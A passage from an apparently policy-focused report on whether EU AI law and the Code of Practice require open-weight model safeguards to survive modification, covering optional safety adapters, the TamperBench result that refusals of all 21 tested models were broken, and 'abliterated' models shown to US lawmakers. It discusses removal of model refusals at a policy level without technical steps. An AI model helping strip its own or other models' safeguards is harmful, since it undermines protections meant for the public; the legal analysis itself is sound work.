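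For risk assessment, "model" generally includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, so a signatory can't test only the version with safeguards and report that the model is safe. It must also leave a safety margin in case people bypass or disable the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before releasing the model.

This is the closest any of these EU texts comes to requiring safeguards that survive modification. But the Code is voluntary, applies only to the most advanced models, and doesn't define "sufficiently robust". The Act's binding duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is more general.

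A strict reading would rule out some releases. TamperBench broke the refusals of all 21 open-weight models it tested, so a signatory that relied on refusals to justify releasing weights would struggle to call those refusals robust. The signatory could more easily rely on filtering the training data, which the Code lists as an example of a safeguard, or it could keep the weights private.

### Would an optional safety adapter count?

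A developer who follows Hartford's plan would publish an unaligned model with a safety adapter that users can load or ignore. None of these official texts specifies how the law would treat this, so the answer here is an interpretation.

If the model is below the systemic-risk level, the developer has no duty under these provisions to add safeguards, so it can include the adapter or leave it out.

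If the model does have systemic risk, the developer can fairly argue that the adapter is a mitigation. The Code's examples include "offering tools for other actors to use to mitigate the systemic risks". A safety adapter fits that description well, since a business could download it to protect its customers. The Code also does not treat an unaligned version as improper in itself. Signatories promise to give enough outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they may do this by publishing the weights.

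A safeguard on the list of examples must also be appropriate to the risk and to how the developer releases the model. An attacker can choose not to load the adapter. The definition of "model" includes versions without safeguards, so the developer would also have to assess the unaligned weights without the adapter.

The most plausible reading of the Act is that an optional adapter counts as a mitigation for people who want the protection, but offers almost none against deliberate misuse. The developer could publish the unaligned model only if its risks were acceptable without the adapter. They might be acceptable if the model never learned the dangerous material, but that would be much harder to show if the adapter were its only protection.

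Merging the adapter into the default download would strengthen the developer's case, because the Code also instructs signatories to consider the versions that people use most. Merging would help with risks that depend on millions of ordinary users, such as large-scale manipulation. Determined attackers could still remove the merged refusals, so for deliberate misuse, ordinary safety training faces much the same legal objection as a detachable adapter.

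A company that hosts the model and keeps the adapter on is in a far better position, because it only has to show that the adapter works and that clever prompts don't defeat it.

### The United States

In late April 2026, the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, a research consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security, demonstrated abliterated models to members of the U.S. House of Representatives. According to NPR, Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said in a video that he was frightened by how readily available the material was on "kind of the black market".

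NPR pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub, where people download these models and the tools for making them, aren't black markets. They are well-known companies, which makes them easier to regulate than anonymous sellers. A legislature could require them to label modified models, restrict access to those models or respond to complaints.

NPR describes no American law that requires safeguards to survive modification, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because a news report isn't a survey of federal and state law. The report discusses research on guardrails that are harder to remove, limits imposed by hosting sites, and testing before release. These are technical ideas and recommendations, whereas the EU imposes legal duties on the original provider, though it requires very little of whoever modifies the model.

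Those duties apply to American developers who offer their models in the EU. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with systemic risk. A developer can avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A start-up that trained nothing could therefore take on all of the original developer's duties, while someone who removes the same model's refusals and uploads the result would normally take on none of them.
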